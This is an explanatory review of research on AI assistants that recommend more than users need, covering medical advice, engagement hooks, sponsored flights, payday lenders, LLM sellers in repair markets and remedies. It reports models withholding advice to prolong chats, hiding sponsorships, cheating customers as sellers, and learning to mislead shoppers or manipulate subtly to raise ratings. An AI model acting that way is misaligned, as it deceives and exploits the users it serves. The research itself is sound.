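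But a good doctor with no fear of lawsuits might show a similar difference. Medicines have side effects and can be dangerous in combination, whereas an ordinary blood test has few risks to warn about. Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong, and doctors often use tests to answer that question.

The scoring also made it easy for a reply to count as recommending a test without caution. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the replies and told it that listing a test with its purpose counts as recommending it. In one of their examples, the chatbot told a patient to have a blood count if her fever lasted beyond the third day or got worse. That counted as a recommendation without caution, although a patient who recovered by then would have no reason to get the test.

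Chen and colleagues also compared how often the six models recommended medicines without caution, which ranged from 10% to 56% of mentions. They argue that the models would have agreed more closely if their caution simply reflected medical evidence. That is reasonable for medicines, but the models did agree closely on medical tests, so the same reasoning gives little support to the claim that developers' choices led the models to recommend tests. The models may have learned to recommend them from similar medical texts, or the scoring rule may have made the models look more alike than they were.

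The hospital's financial incentives are another possible cause. Its income depends on how many services it provides, and Chinese public hospitals no longer earn a mark-up on medicines, so it would earn more from a chatbot that favoured tests over drugs, as this one did. But the six other models also favoured tests, with no hospital to benefit, which counts against this explanation.

Liability is still a good explanation for much of the caution about medicines. In its guidelines at the time, OpenAI told its models to give medical information but not definitive advice, and to refer people to professionals. But for tests, the logs show only that the chatbot recommended them freely, not why. We also don't know how many were unnecessary, because nobody compared the recommendations with what each patient needed.

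### Offers to keep talking

The questions ChatGPT asked the dizzy user weren't excess, because her answers could have changed what she should do. But if an assistant told the driver with grinding brakes which parts to check, then offered to reveal a mistake most drivers make, the offer would be excess. An adviser acting only for the driver would mention the mistake if it mattered and otherwise leave it out.

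Huang and colleagues tested 26 models for nine kinds of unwanted social behaviour, including such "engagement hooks". They gave the models 969 opening messages, which were real messages from ChatGPT users or rewritten versions of them. xAI's Grok-4.7 failed the fewest checks, at 13.8%, and the same company's Grok-3 failed the most, at 67.3%. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%.

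These overall rates are a poor measure of how often assistants try to prolong conversations, because they also cover eight other behaviours, including flattery and claiming to have a human life. The three most common failures were not admitting to being an AI, taking the place of human company and flattery. Flattery was the least common of the three and appeared in 54% of the checks for it, so the average rate for engagement hooks can be no higher than 54%.

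Even 54% would be a ceiling for difficult cases, since Huang and colleagues kept only checks that at least one older model had failed. Ordinary conversations probably contain far fewer hooks. Huang and colleagues started with 1.4 million English opening messages and ended up with 322 real ones, partly because they kept only small talk and removed near-duplicates, but also because clear violations were rare.

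When the researchers tested 15 of the same models on conversations of two to five turns, every model failed at least one check in a larger share of conversations than of single messages. This is partly because the models wrote more replies, which gave them more chances to add a hook. In small talk, the user may also want another message, so a hook there may do less harm than one after a question about brakes.

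Companies seem able to reduce this group of behaviours. The lowest failure rate among the models fell from 27.2% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, to 13.8% for Grok-4.7, released in September. Engagement hooks may not have become rarer, though, because an overall rate can fall while one of its parts rises. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, failed to disclose that it was an AI more often than its predecessor.

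### Research steps that users turned down

Another method is to ask people directly which steps they want. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that searches scientific papers and writes long reports. Before the agent wrote each report, a language model proposed eight actions, such as comparing methods in a table or adding a section on datasets. Nineteen computer science researchers chose the ones they wanted and explained their choices.

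They accepted about 65% of 8,103 proposals. Of the roughly 2,900 they rejected, they turned down 261 (about 9%) because the proposal went beyond what they needed, and 397 because it would have narrowed the report too much. One researcher declined a proposal to compare an interpretability technique with others because he was "just curious" about that technique.

The researchers welcomed some extras much less than others. They accepted 80% of proposals to summarise the main points, but only 59% of those to add software tools and other resources, and 49% of those to draw connections with other fields. The last two are easy to think of for almost any topic.

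These figures don't show how often a research agent does unnecessary work when left alone. The design called for eight proposals even if two would have been enough, which leads to rejections. But ticking a box only committed the researchers to some extra reading, so they may have accepted steps they wouldn't have paid for. Balepur and colleagues also studied experts choosing within their own field, who can recognise an unneeded step more easily than the driver can.

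Even experts wanted different things depending on their purpose. Five months later, 18 of the researchers looked again at some of their earlier questions and often made different choices. One had first accepted a definition of fall detection because it suited his audience, but the second time he was thinking of himself as the reader and rejected it because he already knew what a fall was. An agent could not have inferred from the question alone which reader he had in mind.

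### What happens when time is short

An assistant in a chat window can usually recommend any number of things. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that had to choose. Each model played the role of 137 physicians deciding which preventive services to discuss with two invented patients. The study compared the models' choices with those of 137 real physicians who had answered the same questions in 2017.

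The models ranked the services much as the physicians did, and both became more selective when time was short. Counting the physicians as one group and each model as another, the median group prioritised 11.5 services for a patient eligible for 13 in a 40-minute visit, but only four when five minutes were available for prevention. This suggests that models can shorten a list when told that time is limited, though users rarely tell them.

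The shortest lists weren't always the best. Avnat and colleagues chose only services that American guidelines recommend, and lifestyle advice is among the more valuable of these. But when the physicians were divided over whether to bring up diet, exercise or weight in the short visits, 38% of them would probably have done so, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians. If assistants do the same with real patients, they may recommend plenty of tests but neglect to suggest more exercise.

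This was role-play with models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers told them to follow the 2017 guidelines. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use than the hospital experiment, but it shows that in at least one setting models don't recommend more than physicians.

### Telling the causes apart

An assistant could recommend the driver's unnecessary battery test because of engagement incentives, liability concerns, a preference for long answers or real uncertainty, but each cause should leave different evidence.

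| Suspected cause | What it would add | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Teasers, needless questions and advice saved for the next message | The assistant asks too little, or its extra advice needs no reply |
| Fear of liability | Tests, warnings and referrals where a mistake could injure someone | The assistant adds as much for harmless problems, or misses clear dangers |
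| Preference for long answers | Any plausible extra item | The extra items remain when the answer has to be short |
| Real uncertainty | Checks for causes that the user hasn't ruled out | The extra items remain after she rules those causes out |

Engagement incentives don't explain the medical evidence well. An assistant rewarded for further messages should ask the dizzy user a question and wait for her reply, as a good adviser would, but the models Hua and colleagues tested often didn't ask. A reward for return visits is harder to rule out, because a user given a long list of medical tests may come back to ask about the results.

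Fear of liability could explain the warnings about medicines, but ChatGPT Health also missed emergencies, which a company afraid of lawsuits would most want to avoid. The company may have tried to prevent these misses and failed, so they don't rule out liability as a motive. But we can't explain the assistant's advice just by assuming that it always takes the legally safest course.

Uncertainty explains much of ChatGPT's answer about dizziness, because it had almost no information, but not why a model's advice changes with a patient's tone. GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell by 6 percentage points even in those of Gourabathina and colleagues' cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewriting. Some of the rewriting may have changed the medical facts slightly, but the physicians evidently didn't think it mattered.

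A preference for long answers is consistent with the list of warning signs, the unprompted tests and the missing questions, partly because it predicts little about which items an assistant will add. Nobody has shown that it caused any of them.

A researcher could test these explanations by making small changes to the driver's message. Suppose the assistant recommends all five checks, and the researcher then adds to the message that a garage tested the exhaust, engine and battery yesterday and found nothing wrong. If the assistant drops those three checks, it was probably covering possibilities that the first message left open. If it still recommends a battery test, uncertainty about the battery doesn't explain the recommendation well.

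Next, she limits the answer to 40 words. An assistant that just tends to fill space should drop the battery before the brake discs. If it drops the discs and keeps the battery, something other than a tendency to fill space is leading it to recommend the battery. She can also ask about a rattling glovebox instead of grinding brakes. If the extra checks come from caution about lawsuits, there should then be far fewer of them, because a glovebox is unlikely to hurt anyone. If they come from a tendency to write long answers, there should be about as many as before.

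The most revealing sign of an engagement incentive would be an assistant holding back an item the user needs. Suppose it recommends checking the brake pads, then offers to name one more part that drivers often forget, which turns out to be the discs. Avoiding liability or favoring long answers would be a reason to name the discs at once, and uncertainty would be a reason to ask about the noise. Leaving the discs for the next message makes sense mainly if training rewarded the assistant for getting another message. The assistant could also have copied the tactic from web pages that use it to get clicks, so the company would still have to train the model with and without the reward to find out.

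## What do assistants do when their operator gains from an extra action?

Many assistants push the action that benefits their operator, even when the operator's instructions only encourage it. How often they do this differs greatly between models, and a model that doesn't do it in one situation may do it in another. Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers wrote the incentive into the assistant's instructions, so it shows how assistants behave when an operator states what it wants.

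### A cheap flight and a sponsored one

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models play the assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two economy flights with similar times. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from a sponsoring airline, cost $1,200 to $1,500. The standing instructions asked the model to favour the sponsors but didn't require it; one version read "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". The researchers chose the sponsors at random each time so that a model's preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and reasoning setting.

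Eighteen of the 23 models suggested the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

An adviser acting only for the customer would almost always suggest the cheaper flight. The excess here is a more expensive version of something the customer needs, like a full repair for a minor problem. At the midpoints of the price ranges, the sponsored ticket costs the customer about $750 more, and a 10% commission on it would earn the website $135. If every customer followed GPT-5.1's suggestions, the average customer would overspend by about $375.

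The set-up probably exaggerates the problem. A real booking site would normally show both prices, but here the model had to pick one flight. A model that picked the sponsored one was also doing roughly what its operator had asked.

### What changed the suggestions

The models suggested the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to disadvantaged ones 49%. Details such as the customer's job, for example neurosurgeon or fast-food worker, indicated which group she belonged to. Claude Opus 4.5 treated the two groups almost alike. The paper's figures for Gemini 3 Pro are inconsistent, but all show a large gap.

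Wealth may not be the whole explanation, because the well-off customers were flying to a concert or a professional retreat, while the others had urgent problems with family, work or housing. Neither group needed the more expensive ticket. The models seem to have favoured the sponsor more when the customer could more easily afford it, whereas the taxi drivers in Athens cheated passengers who wouldn't notice.

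Letting the models reason before they answered widened the gap between well-off customers and the others. The models suggested the sponsored flight to well-off customers about 17 percentage points more often and to the others 9 points less often, although the second change could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception and never suggested the sponsored flight to a well-off customer when it used extended reasoning.

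In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models the website's commission (1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price) and how much money the customer had (from $400 to $200,000). They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of suggesting the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α reflects how often the model favours the sponsor under average conditions, and β and γ are the weights it gives to the customer's loss and the company's gain. The researchers divided the loss and the gain by their standard deviations to make the weights comparable. When the models reasoned first, β was larger than γ for 20 of the 22 models listed.

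For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, a commission one standard deviation above average raises the predicted rate from 33% to 41%. The same commission barely changes Gemini 3 Pro's rate, which stays at 9%. But if the extra cost is one standard deviation smaller relative to the customer's wealth, Gemini's rate rises from 9% to 56%.

This part of the study comes closest to varying only the incentive, and the incentive had little effect on most models. A human adviser would probably care whether his commission was 1% or 20%, and in Inderst and Ottaviani's economic model a higher commission makes his advice more biased. These AI models acted more as if they were following a guideline, regardless of how much it earned the company. An operator may therefore get much the same excess whether it stands to gain a lot or a little.

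The models also suggested the sponsored flight to customers who couldn't afford it. On average, they did so 21% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheap flight, and 32% of the time when she could afford neither.

Rewording the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference on average. Wu and colleagues also added a sentence instructing the model to act only in the customer's interests, only in the website's, or in both equally. Most models shifted in the expected direction, though many still suggested some sponsored flights when told to serve only the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini nearly always shifted towards the sponsor, whichever version they were given, and often suggested sponsored flights more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning shifted away from the sponsor with all three versions. I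 don't know of a good explanation for either result.

### When the customer has already chosen

In the second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The model could have booked it, but between 31% and 100% of replies mentioned a more expensive sponsored flight, depending on the model, the customer and the reasoning setting. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates are between 56% and 90% in the results table, but 28% and 50% in the text.

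Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers in any of the replies, but the models differed in how they described the flights. When Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the customer's choice over 90% of the time, compared with at most 4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

But in at least 95% of these replies, Claude didn't say that the flight was sponsored. Across all models, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship and 21% left out the price. The models had no instructions to disclose or hide either one. Most of these customers would not have known that the website stood to gain from the suggestion.

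### Promoting help with a problem already solved

The third experiment is most like the driver's unneeded battery test, because it tested an extra action rather than a more expensive one. Wu and colleagues gave ten models maths problems from a standard collection that many current models can solve almost perfectly. In each case, the user wrote that he needed help with the problem. The standing instructions named three study services, Chegg, Brainly and Photomath, and told the model to promote them "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit".

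All ten models tried to solve the problem every time, so none withheld help to send the user to a sponsor. But seven also promoted a study service in some answers. The rate was 47% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 39% for Gemini 3 Pro (the paper's introduction gives 31%) and 25% for Claude Opus 4.5. The other three, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, never did.

Most of the promotions here went beyond what the operator had asked for, whereas a model that favoured the sponsor in the flight experiment was following its instructions. The instructions here allowed a promotion only if the user needed it, and a user who has just received a full solution seldom needs another service to solve the same problem. An operator could sincerely instruct an assistant to promote a service only when users need it and still end up with one that over-recommends.

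Reasoning first often made this worse, raising the rate from 13% to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 37% to 54% for DeepSeek V3.1. Perhaps a model that reasons about whether a study service could help will usually find some way it could, even when the user doesn't need it.

Some of the promotions may have been reasonable. A student who asks for help with one problem may be struggling with the whole topic, and a good tutor might suggest more practice, though probably not only with three companies that had paid. A brief mention at the end of an answer also takes little of the student's time. Wu and colleagues didn't run the test without the sponsorship instruction, so we don't know how often the models would have named these companies anyway, though it was probably rare.

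The same instruction produced very different results when the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans to people who need cash quickly. The users had problems such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the lenders in at most 1% of its answers, while the other nine models each did so in at least 60%.

| Model | Suggested the dearer flight | Brought it up after the customer had chosen | Promoted a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
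|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 47% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 0% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 39% | 60% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 25% | 0–1% |

GPT-5.1 never promoted a study service but often suggested a payday lender, possibly because it can solve a maths problem itself but can't lend money, so the loan seemed necessary. An adviser acting only for the user would first suggest asking the landlord for more time or looking for a cheaper loan. Claude almost never suggested the payday lender but promoted the study service in a quarter of its answers, so training a model to avoid harm may not stop it from recommending things that are harmless but useless.

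### Shoppers with real money

The customers in these experiments were fictional, so the results can't show whether real people would have followed the advice. In the online magazine ProMarket, Zac and Gal describe a laboratory experiment in which 265 people had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary online search, and others used ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within their budget.

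People who used any of the assistants spent more than those who used search. The increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at more than €1 on average, or at least 7% of the budget. The items they bought had Amazon ratings similar to those of the items the search group chose. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, but they give no evidence that the extra money bought better items.

Shoppers who used an assistant spent more than those who used search, even though they trusted their tool less and found the task harder. According to Zac and Gal, the shoppers didn't notice the steering. In one conversation, the customised assistant asked a shopper who wanted a black T-shirt whether he wouldn't prefer something "a little more premium".

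Part of the increase had nothing to do with the instruction, since ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending too. The instruction's own effect is the difference between the two versions of ChatGPT, which is smaller than the difference between the customised version and search. Zac and Gal attribute much of the extra spending to the choice of products. The assistants favoured well-known brands, which tend to cost more, while Amazon's search favours items that sell well. A model could easily have picked up that preference for well-known brands from its training text, without anyone gaining from it.

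### Language models as sellers

In the experiments described so far, the assistant recommended something that another company sold. Erlei, and later Erlei and Meub, gave the model the role of seller in the same repair market that Dulleck and colleagues had tested with people. Each market had four sellers and four customers.

The researchers varied whether customers could verify the repair and whether sellers were liable for fixing the problem. In the repeated markets, they also varied whether customers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds. Finally, they changed one sentence in the seller's instructions. Three versions told the seller to maximise its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the customer, or to maximise their combined payoff, and a fourth gave no goal.

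Erlei and Meub used copies of GPT-5.1 as both sellers and customers, and compared the results with Dulleck and colleagues' results for human players. The ranges below cover four markets of 16 rounds each, all without liability. The markets differed in whether they had verifiability and whether customers could recognise sellers. Overcharging was possible only in the two markets without verifiability.

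| Seller | Undertreated major problems | Overtreated minor problems | Overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36–73% | 8–19% | 62–79% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 87–100% | 0% | 62–100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 97–100% | 0% | 95–99% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 0–5% | 25–39% | 4–21% |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 3–13% | 7–32% | 7% |

The selfish sellers never overtreated anyone because overtreatment didn't pay. When customers could verify the repair, competition had pushed the price of a full repair down to about 5, and it cost the seller 6, so every full repair lost money. When customers couldn't verify it, a seller earned more by doing the cheap repair and billing for the full one. We therefore can't infer from these markets how often GPT-5.1 would overtreat customers if overtreatment were profitable.

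The sellers with a fairness objective overtreated more than people did, and the prices help explain why. Suppose the cheap repair sells for 4 and the full one for 7, close to the average prices in one of these markets. If a customer has a minor problem, the cheap repair leaves her with 6 and the seller with 2. The full repair leaves her with 3 and the seller with 1. Overtreating her halves the gap between them, from 4 to 2, but makes both worse off. An operator who tells an assistant to be fair to both sides might get unnecessary work that benefits neither.

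The instructions with no stated goal were not neutral, so their results are weak evidence that GPT-5.1 is selfish by default. They directed the model to act as a participant, find a strategy and plan ahead, and reminded it that it had no legal duty to solve the customer's problem. They also called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", with nothing to suggest that one was a driver with bad brakes. A model could reasonably take these instructions to mean that it should try to win.

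Human sellers responded more to the rules of the market than GPT-5.1 with a selfish goal did. They undertreated 73% of major problems when customers could neither verify the repair nor recognise the seller, and 36% when customers could do both. GPT-5.1 undertreated nearly everyone in all four markets. But human honesty also depends on the setting. Sellers overcharged between 62% and 79% of customers in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory, but only 15% to 20% of sellers chose to overcharge when Erlei ran a single round online with American participants.

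The stakes in Erlei and Meub's markets were imaginary, which might have made cheating seem harmless. Erlei's earlier experiments partly address this objection. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sell to real people and truthfully told it that its choices would affect their earnings. When instructed to maximise the seller's payoff, it gave every customer the cheap repair unless it was liable, in which case it carried out the right repair but always charged for the full one.

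In one version, Erlei also gave the model 300 customers' choices from a market with human sellers. When repairs were verifiable, the model then set prices of 4 and 8, which give equal mark-ups, so it earned nothing extra from the wrong repair. It attracted more customers than the versions without that data, but it still undertreated every customer who came to it with a major problem.

Human customers were wary of the model. In the market without verifiability or liability, 66% of them went to a seller when the sellers were people, but only 44% to 50% did when the sellers were copies of Claude. Sellers still earned more by using the model. Four copies of Claude earned a total of 5.2 to 10 in the same market, mostly at the customers' expense, compared with 3.2 for four human sellers.

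### Stated and trained-in incentives

An incentive is *stated* if it appears in the assistant's instructions, and *trained-in* if training rewarded the behaviour it encourages. Reading the instructions can reveal a stated incentive, and deleting the sentence removes it, but neither works for a trained-in incentive.

These experiments didn't test for an incentive learned in training, which is usually what people mean when they worry that assistants recommend too much because their makers want engagement. None of the instructions rewarded further messages or return visits, and a customer who books the sponsored flight has little reason to keep talking.

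Two of the results appeared without an instruction to sell, but they could be explained without a hidden incentive such as a reward for engagement. GPT-5.1 cheated customers when it had no stated goal, possibly because of how the researchers described the game. Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini led shoppers to spend more, which could come from a preference for famous brands.

Training affects how a model responds to a stated incentive. Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 received the same instructions about sponsors, and one suggested the more expensive flight about three times as often as the other. Most of that difference probably comes from their training. So a company could train a model that readily follows commercial instructions without ever rewarding it for selling anything.

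The exact rates may already be out of date, because the newest models in these experiments are from late 2025 and their makers have since released successors. Social behaviour improved within months in Huang and colleagues' tests, and commercial behaviour could change just as quickly, though not necessarily for the better. In the flight experiment, larger and newer models favoured the customer more in the Claude and Gemini families, but less in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

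The results are relevant even though the researchers wrote the incentive themselves, because operators can write such instructions too. A booking site that rents a model can ask it to favour sponsors with a single sentence. OpenAI says it keeps the ads in ChatGPT separate from the answers, so the flight experiment is a better guide to a shop's or travel site's own assistant than to ChatGPT.

The experiments can't show how many operators do this. Erlei provides limited evidence from a study that let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal. A large majority used the model, and a slight majority of those chose a goal that took the customer's payoff into account. Many of the rest told it to maximise their own payoff. The sellers were playing for small sums, and a company with shareholders might choose differently. In the market without verifiability or liability, sellers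 earned the most when the model worked only for them and customers couldn't see its instructions.

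## What reduces over-recommendation, and at what cost?

Most of the remedies people propose for AI assistants have already been tried on human advisers. Nearly all of them have a side effect, usually that clients miss some advice they needed.

### Changing the payment

The obvious remedy is to stop paying advisers for recommending more. From the start of 2013, British regulators barred financial advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommended to the public, so advisers had to agree a fee with each client instead. The Netherlands introduced a similar ban that year, which also covered mortgages and complex insurance.

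The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the British reform for the regulator in 2014. Sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of those that had paid little or nothing rose. We would expect this if commissions had been influencing the advice, but it isn't proof, because the regulator also raised the qualifications advisers needed.

Critics say that poorer clients lost access to advice because of the ban, and some evidence supports them. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (HM Treasury and Financial Conduct Authority, 2016) reports that the share of advice firms that asked for a minimum portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. This is unsurprising, since good advice that takes eight hours at £150 an hour costs £1,200, which is 0.6% of a £200,000 portfolio but 12% of a £10,000 one.

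But a 3% commission on £10,000 is only £300, so an adviser on commission would also have lost money by spending eight hours on the smaller client. That client may have lost only a short conversation that ended in a sale. Some people surely lost advice they needed, especially about pensions, but a count of clients turned away can't show how many. An official Dutch evaluation in 2018 was broadly favourable, although some people in the Netherlands now avoid the fee by buying without advice.

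A ban on commissions can also leave the same incentive in place, because an adviser's pay can still depend on the client's decision when the client is the one paying. Many British advisers on pension transfers charged clients a fee only if the transfer went ahead. The regulator's starting assumption was that most people should keep a pension with a guaranteed income, but advisers recommended that 69% of the roughly 235,000 people they advised between 2015 and 2018 give theirs up. In 2020 the regulator banned most of these fees too.

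An operator could stop taking commissions without turning poorer users away, since serving one more user costs it very little, but it would have to replace the income, perhaps by limiting free use. It could also charge by result, though this has problems too. Intercom, which sells customer-service assistants to businesses, has charged 99 cents for each conversation its assistant resolves, and it counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. This gives Intercom no reason to prolong the conversation, but it earns the same whether the customer got an answer or gave up.

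### Disclosing the incentive

Disclosing a conflict of interest is less burdensome than banning it and leaves the choice to the client, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more when students guessed high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they knew the students would be told of this incentive.

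The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average guess was about $18 with disclosure and $17 without it, and disclosure increased both their errors and the advisers' earnings. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or they may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead a client who had been warned.

Later experiments suggest that the result depends on the setting. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosure had no significant effect on the advice. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them turned it down if they would have to disclose it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that clients trusted an adviser less after he revealed a conflict, yet felt more pressure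 to follow his advice, because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when clients could decide in private.

Disclosure can also move the excess elsewhere. When India required insurance agents to reveal their commission on one type of policy, the agents in Anagol, Cole and Sarkar's study switched to recommending other high-commission policies that didn't require disclosure. Disclosure can also put clients off good advice. Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, tested a statement of the mortgage broker's pay on more than 500 recent borrowers. When the broker's loan was the cheaper one, the statement made borrowers less likely to recognise that.

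A driver is unlikely to worry about offending an assistant, so social pressure should matter less. The exaggeration could still carry over without any guilt, because if training rewards bookings and users discount advice that carries a warning, the model can learn to recommend more forcefully. A model also can't be relied on to disclose a sponsorship itself, since most replies in the flight experiment that mentioned a sponsored flight left out the sponsorship. A booking site would do better to label such flights automatically, though a label can't describe an incentive that the company doesn't know its training created.

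### Separating diagnosis from sale

In July 2000, South Korea banned doctors from selling the drugs they prescribed. *Antibiotic use following a Korean national policy to prohibit medication dispensing by physicians* (Park, Soumerai and colleagues, 2005) compared prescriptions before and after the ban. For viral illnesses, which antibiotics don't cure, the share of patients prescribed antibiotics fell from 80.8% to 72.8%. For bacterial illnesses, it fell only from 91.6% to 89.7%. The ban therefore cut mostly unneeded prescriptions, but the great majority of those remained, which suggests that profit was only one cause.

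Taiwan began separating drug prescribing from dispensing in stages from 1997, but clinics could keep dispensing if they employed a pharmacist on site. Chou, Yip and colleagues (2003) found in *Impact of separating drug prescribing and dispensing on provider behaviour* that only clinics without their own pharmacist prescribed less after the reform.

An assistant that only recommends checks is already separate from the business that carries them out, unless its operator takes a commission. An agent that both finds and fixes problems combines the two roles. A company could use one model to find bugs and another to fix them, but this would do little to reduce over-recommendation if the company charges by the token for both.

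### Second opinions

Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) report in *Second opinions in markets for expert services* that sellers in a laboratory market overtreated customers less when customers could pay for a second opinion. In the 1970s, some American health plans began to require a second surgeon's opinion before planned operations. In one such programme, the second surgeon did not confirm 17.6% of the operations (McCarthy and Widmer, 1974). A disagreement between two surgeons doesn't show which of them was wrong, though critics of the profession treated all of these operations as unnecessary. The programme also checked only patients whose surgeon had recommended an operation, so it couldn't help those whose surgeon had missed the need for one.

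In an American survey from the 1930s, successive groups of doctors shared a habit of recommending tonsillectomy, even for children whom other doctors had passed as healthy. Of 1,000 schoolchildren in New York, 611 had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 174 of them. A second group of doctors examined the remaining 215 and recommended it for 99. A third group examined the 116 still left and recommended it for 51. Each group recommended the operation for about 45% of the children it saw, though the children should have been healthier each time. After three rounds, only 65 of the original 1,000 had neither had the operation nor been recommended it.

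A second AI model with no stake in the sale could make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an assistant tells 400 of 1,000 drivers to get a battery test they don't need, and the operator shows drivers only the recommendations that a second model confirms. If the second model makes the same mistake equally often but independently, it confirms 160 of the 400. If both models learned the mistake from similar web pages, it might confirm 360. In that case, if it also wrongly rejects one in ten of the brake-pad checks that all 1,000 drivers need, the second opinion would spare 40 drivers an unnecessary battery test but deprive 100 of a brake check.

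A second model may share the first model's habits. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. When Chen and colleagues gave the hospital patients' messages to six other models, all six recommended tests as freely as the hospital's chatbot had. A second model is more likely to help if it sees only the user's message, not the first model's list, and if someone has measured both of its error rates on cases with known answers.

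### Changing what training rewards

If rewarding an assistant for ratings and return visits leads it to over-recommend, a company can instead reward something closer to what users need, such as a finished task, a good result months later, or correct advice to do nothing. It can also subtract points for unneeded actions, though it is hard to decide how many points to subtract.

Suppose the chance of finding a fault is 40% for the driver's brake pads, 25% for the discs, 2% for the exhaust, and 1% each for the engine and the battery. As in the earlier example, a check costs her 5 and finding a fault is worth 100, so a check is worthwhile if its chance of finding a fault is above 5%. The company gives the assistant one point for each recommended check that finds a fault and subtracts *k* points for each one that finds nothing. Recommending a check then raises the expected score only if its chance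 of finding a fault is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

| Penalty for a check that finds nothing | Chance needed to recommend it | What the assistant recommends | Driver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | All five checks | 44 |
| 0.05 | Above 4.8% | Pads and discs | 55 |
| 0.5 | Above 33% | Pads only | 35 |
| 1 | Above 50% | Nothing | 0 |

The small penalty removes the three needless checks and no others. A penalty ten times as large leaves the driver worse off than no penalty. Deducting one point for each miss produces an assistant that never sends anyone with grinding brakes to a garage.

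One problem is that this reward depends on what each check happened to find. The company could instead score the assistant against what experts thought necessary from the message alone. But the assistant can't be certain what the experts will say either. If it is 80% sure that they would want the discs checked, and the penalty for an unneeded item is five times the reward for a needed one, it will still leave the discs out. Gloaguen and colleagues' coding agents showed the same trade-off without any retraining. An instruction that reduced needless edits also made one of the agents leave more faulty repairs alone.

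*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to reward chatbots for later outcomes. The researchers trained chatbots to advise simulated customers, including shoppers. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, the chatbots learned to mislead them about what the products could do, so ratings rose while the shoppers' real gains fell. In another version, the person or program rating the advice first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase. Chatbots trained this way served shoppers much better, including in tests with human participants.

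Simulating the outcome works well if the outcome reveals the mistake, as when a shopper gets a television home and finds that it lacks the feature she wanted. It works less well for credence goods, where buyers often can't tell even afterward whether they needed what they bought. A driver may still be grateful for a clean battery test, so the simulation would also have to show her that the battery was almost certainly fine beforehand.

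*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used another reward, based on the likely outcome of the whole conversation. It combined task completion, a penalty for length, and a score for how well the model worked with the user. In a test with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent was 10.4% lower than with the comparison model. So a company can train for shorter use without making people less satisfied, at least in tasks such as writing a document, where users can judge the result.

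Safeguards added on top of a bad reward are less dependable. Williams and colleagues trained a model with simulated users, and it learned to encourage harmful choices. They then tried adding ordinary safety training and using another model to screen out harmful examples. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

Companies have also changed the style of their assistants directly. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". In May, an update to its successor reduced overlong answers and bullet points. On October 29, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans, but left the main model on Plus and Pro unchanged.

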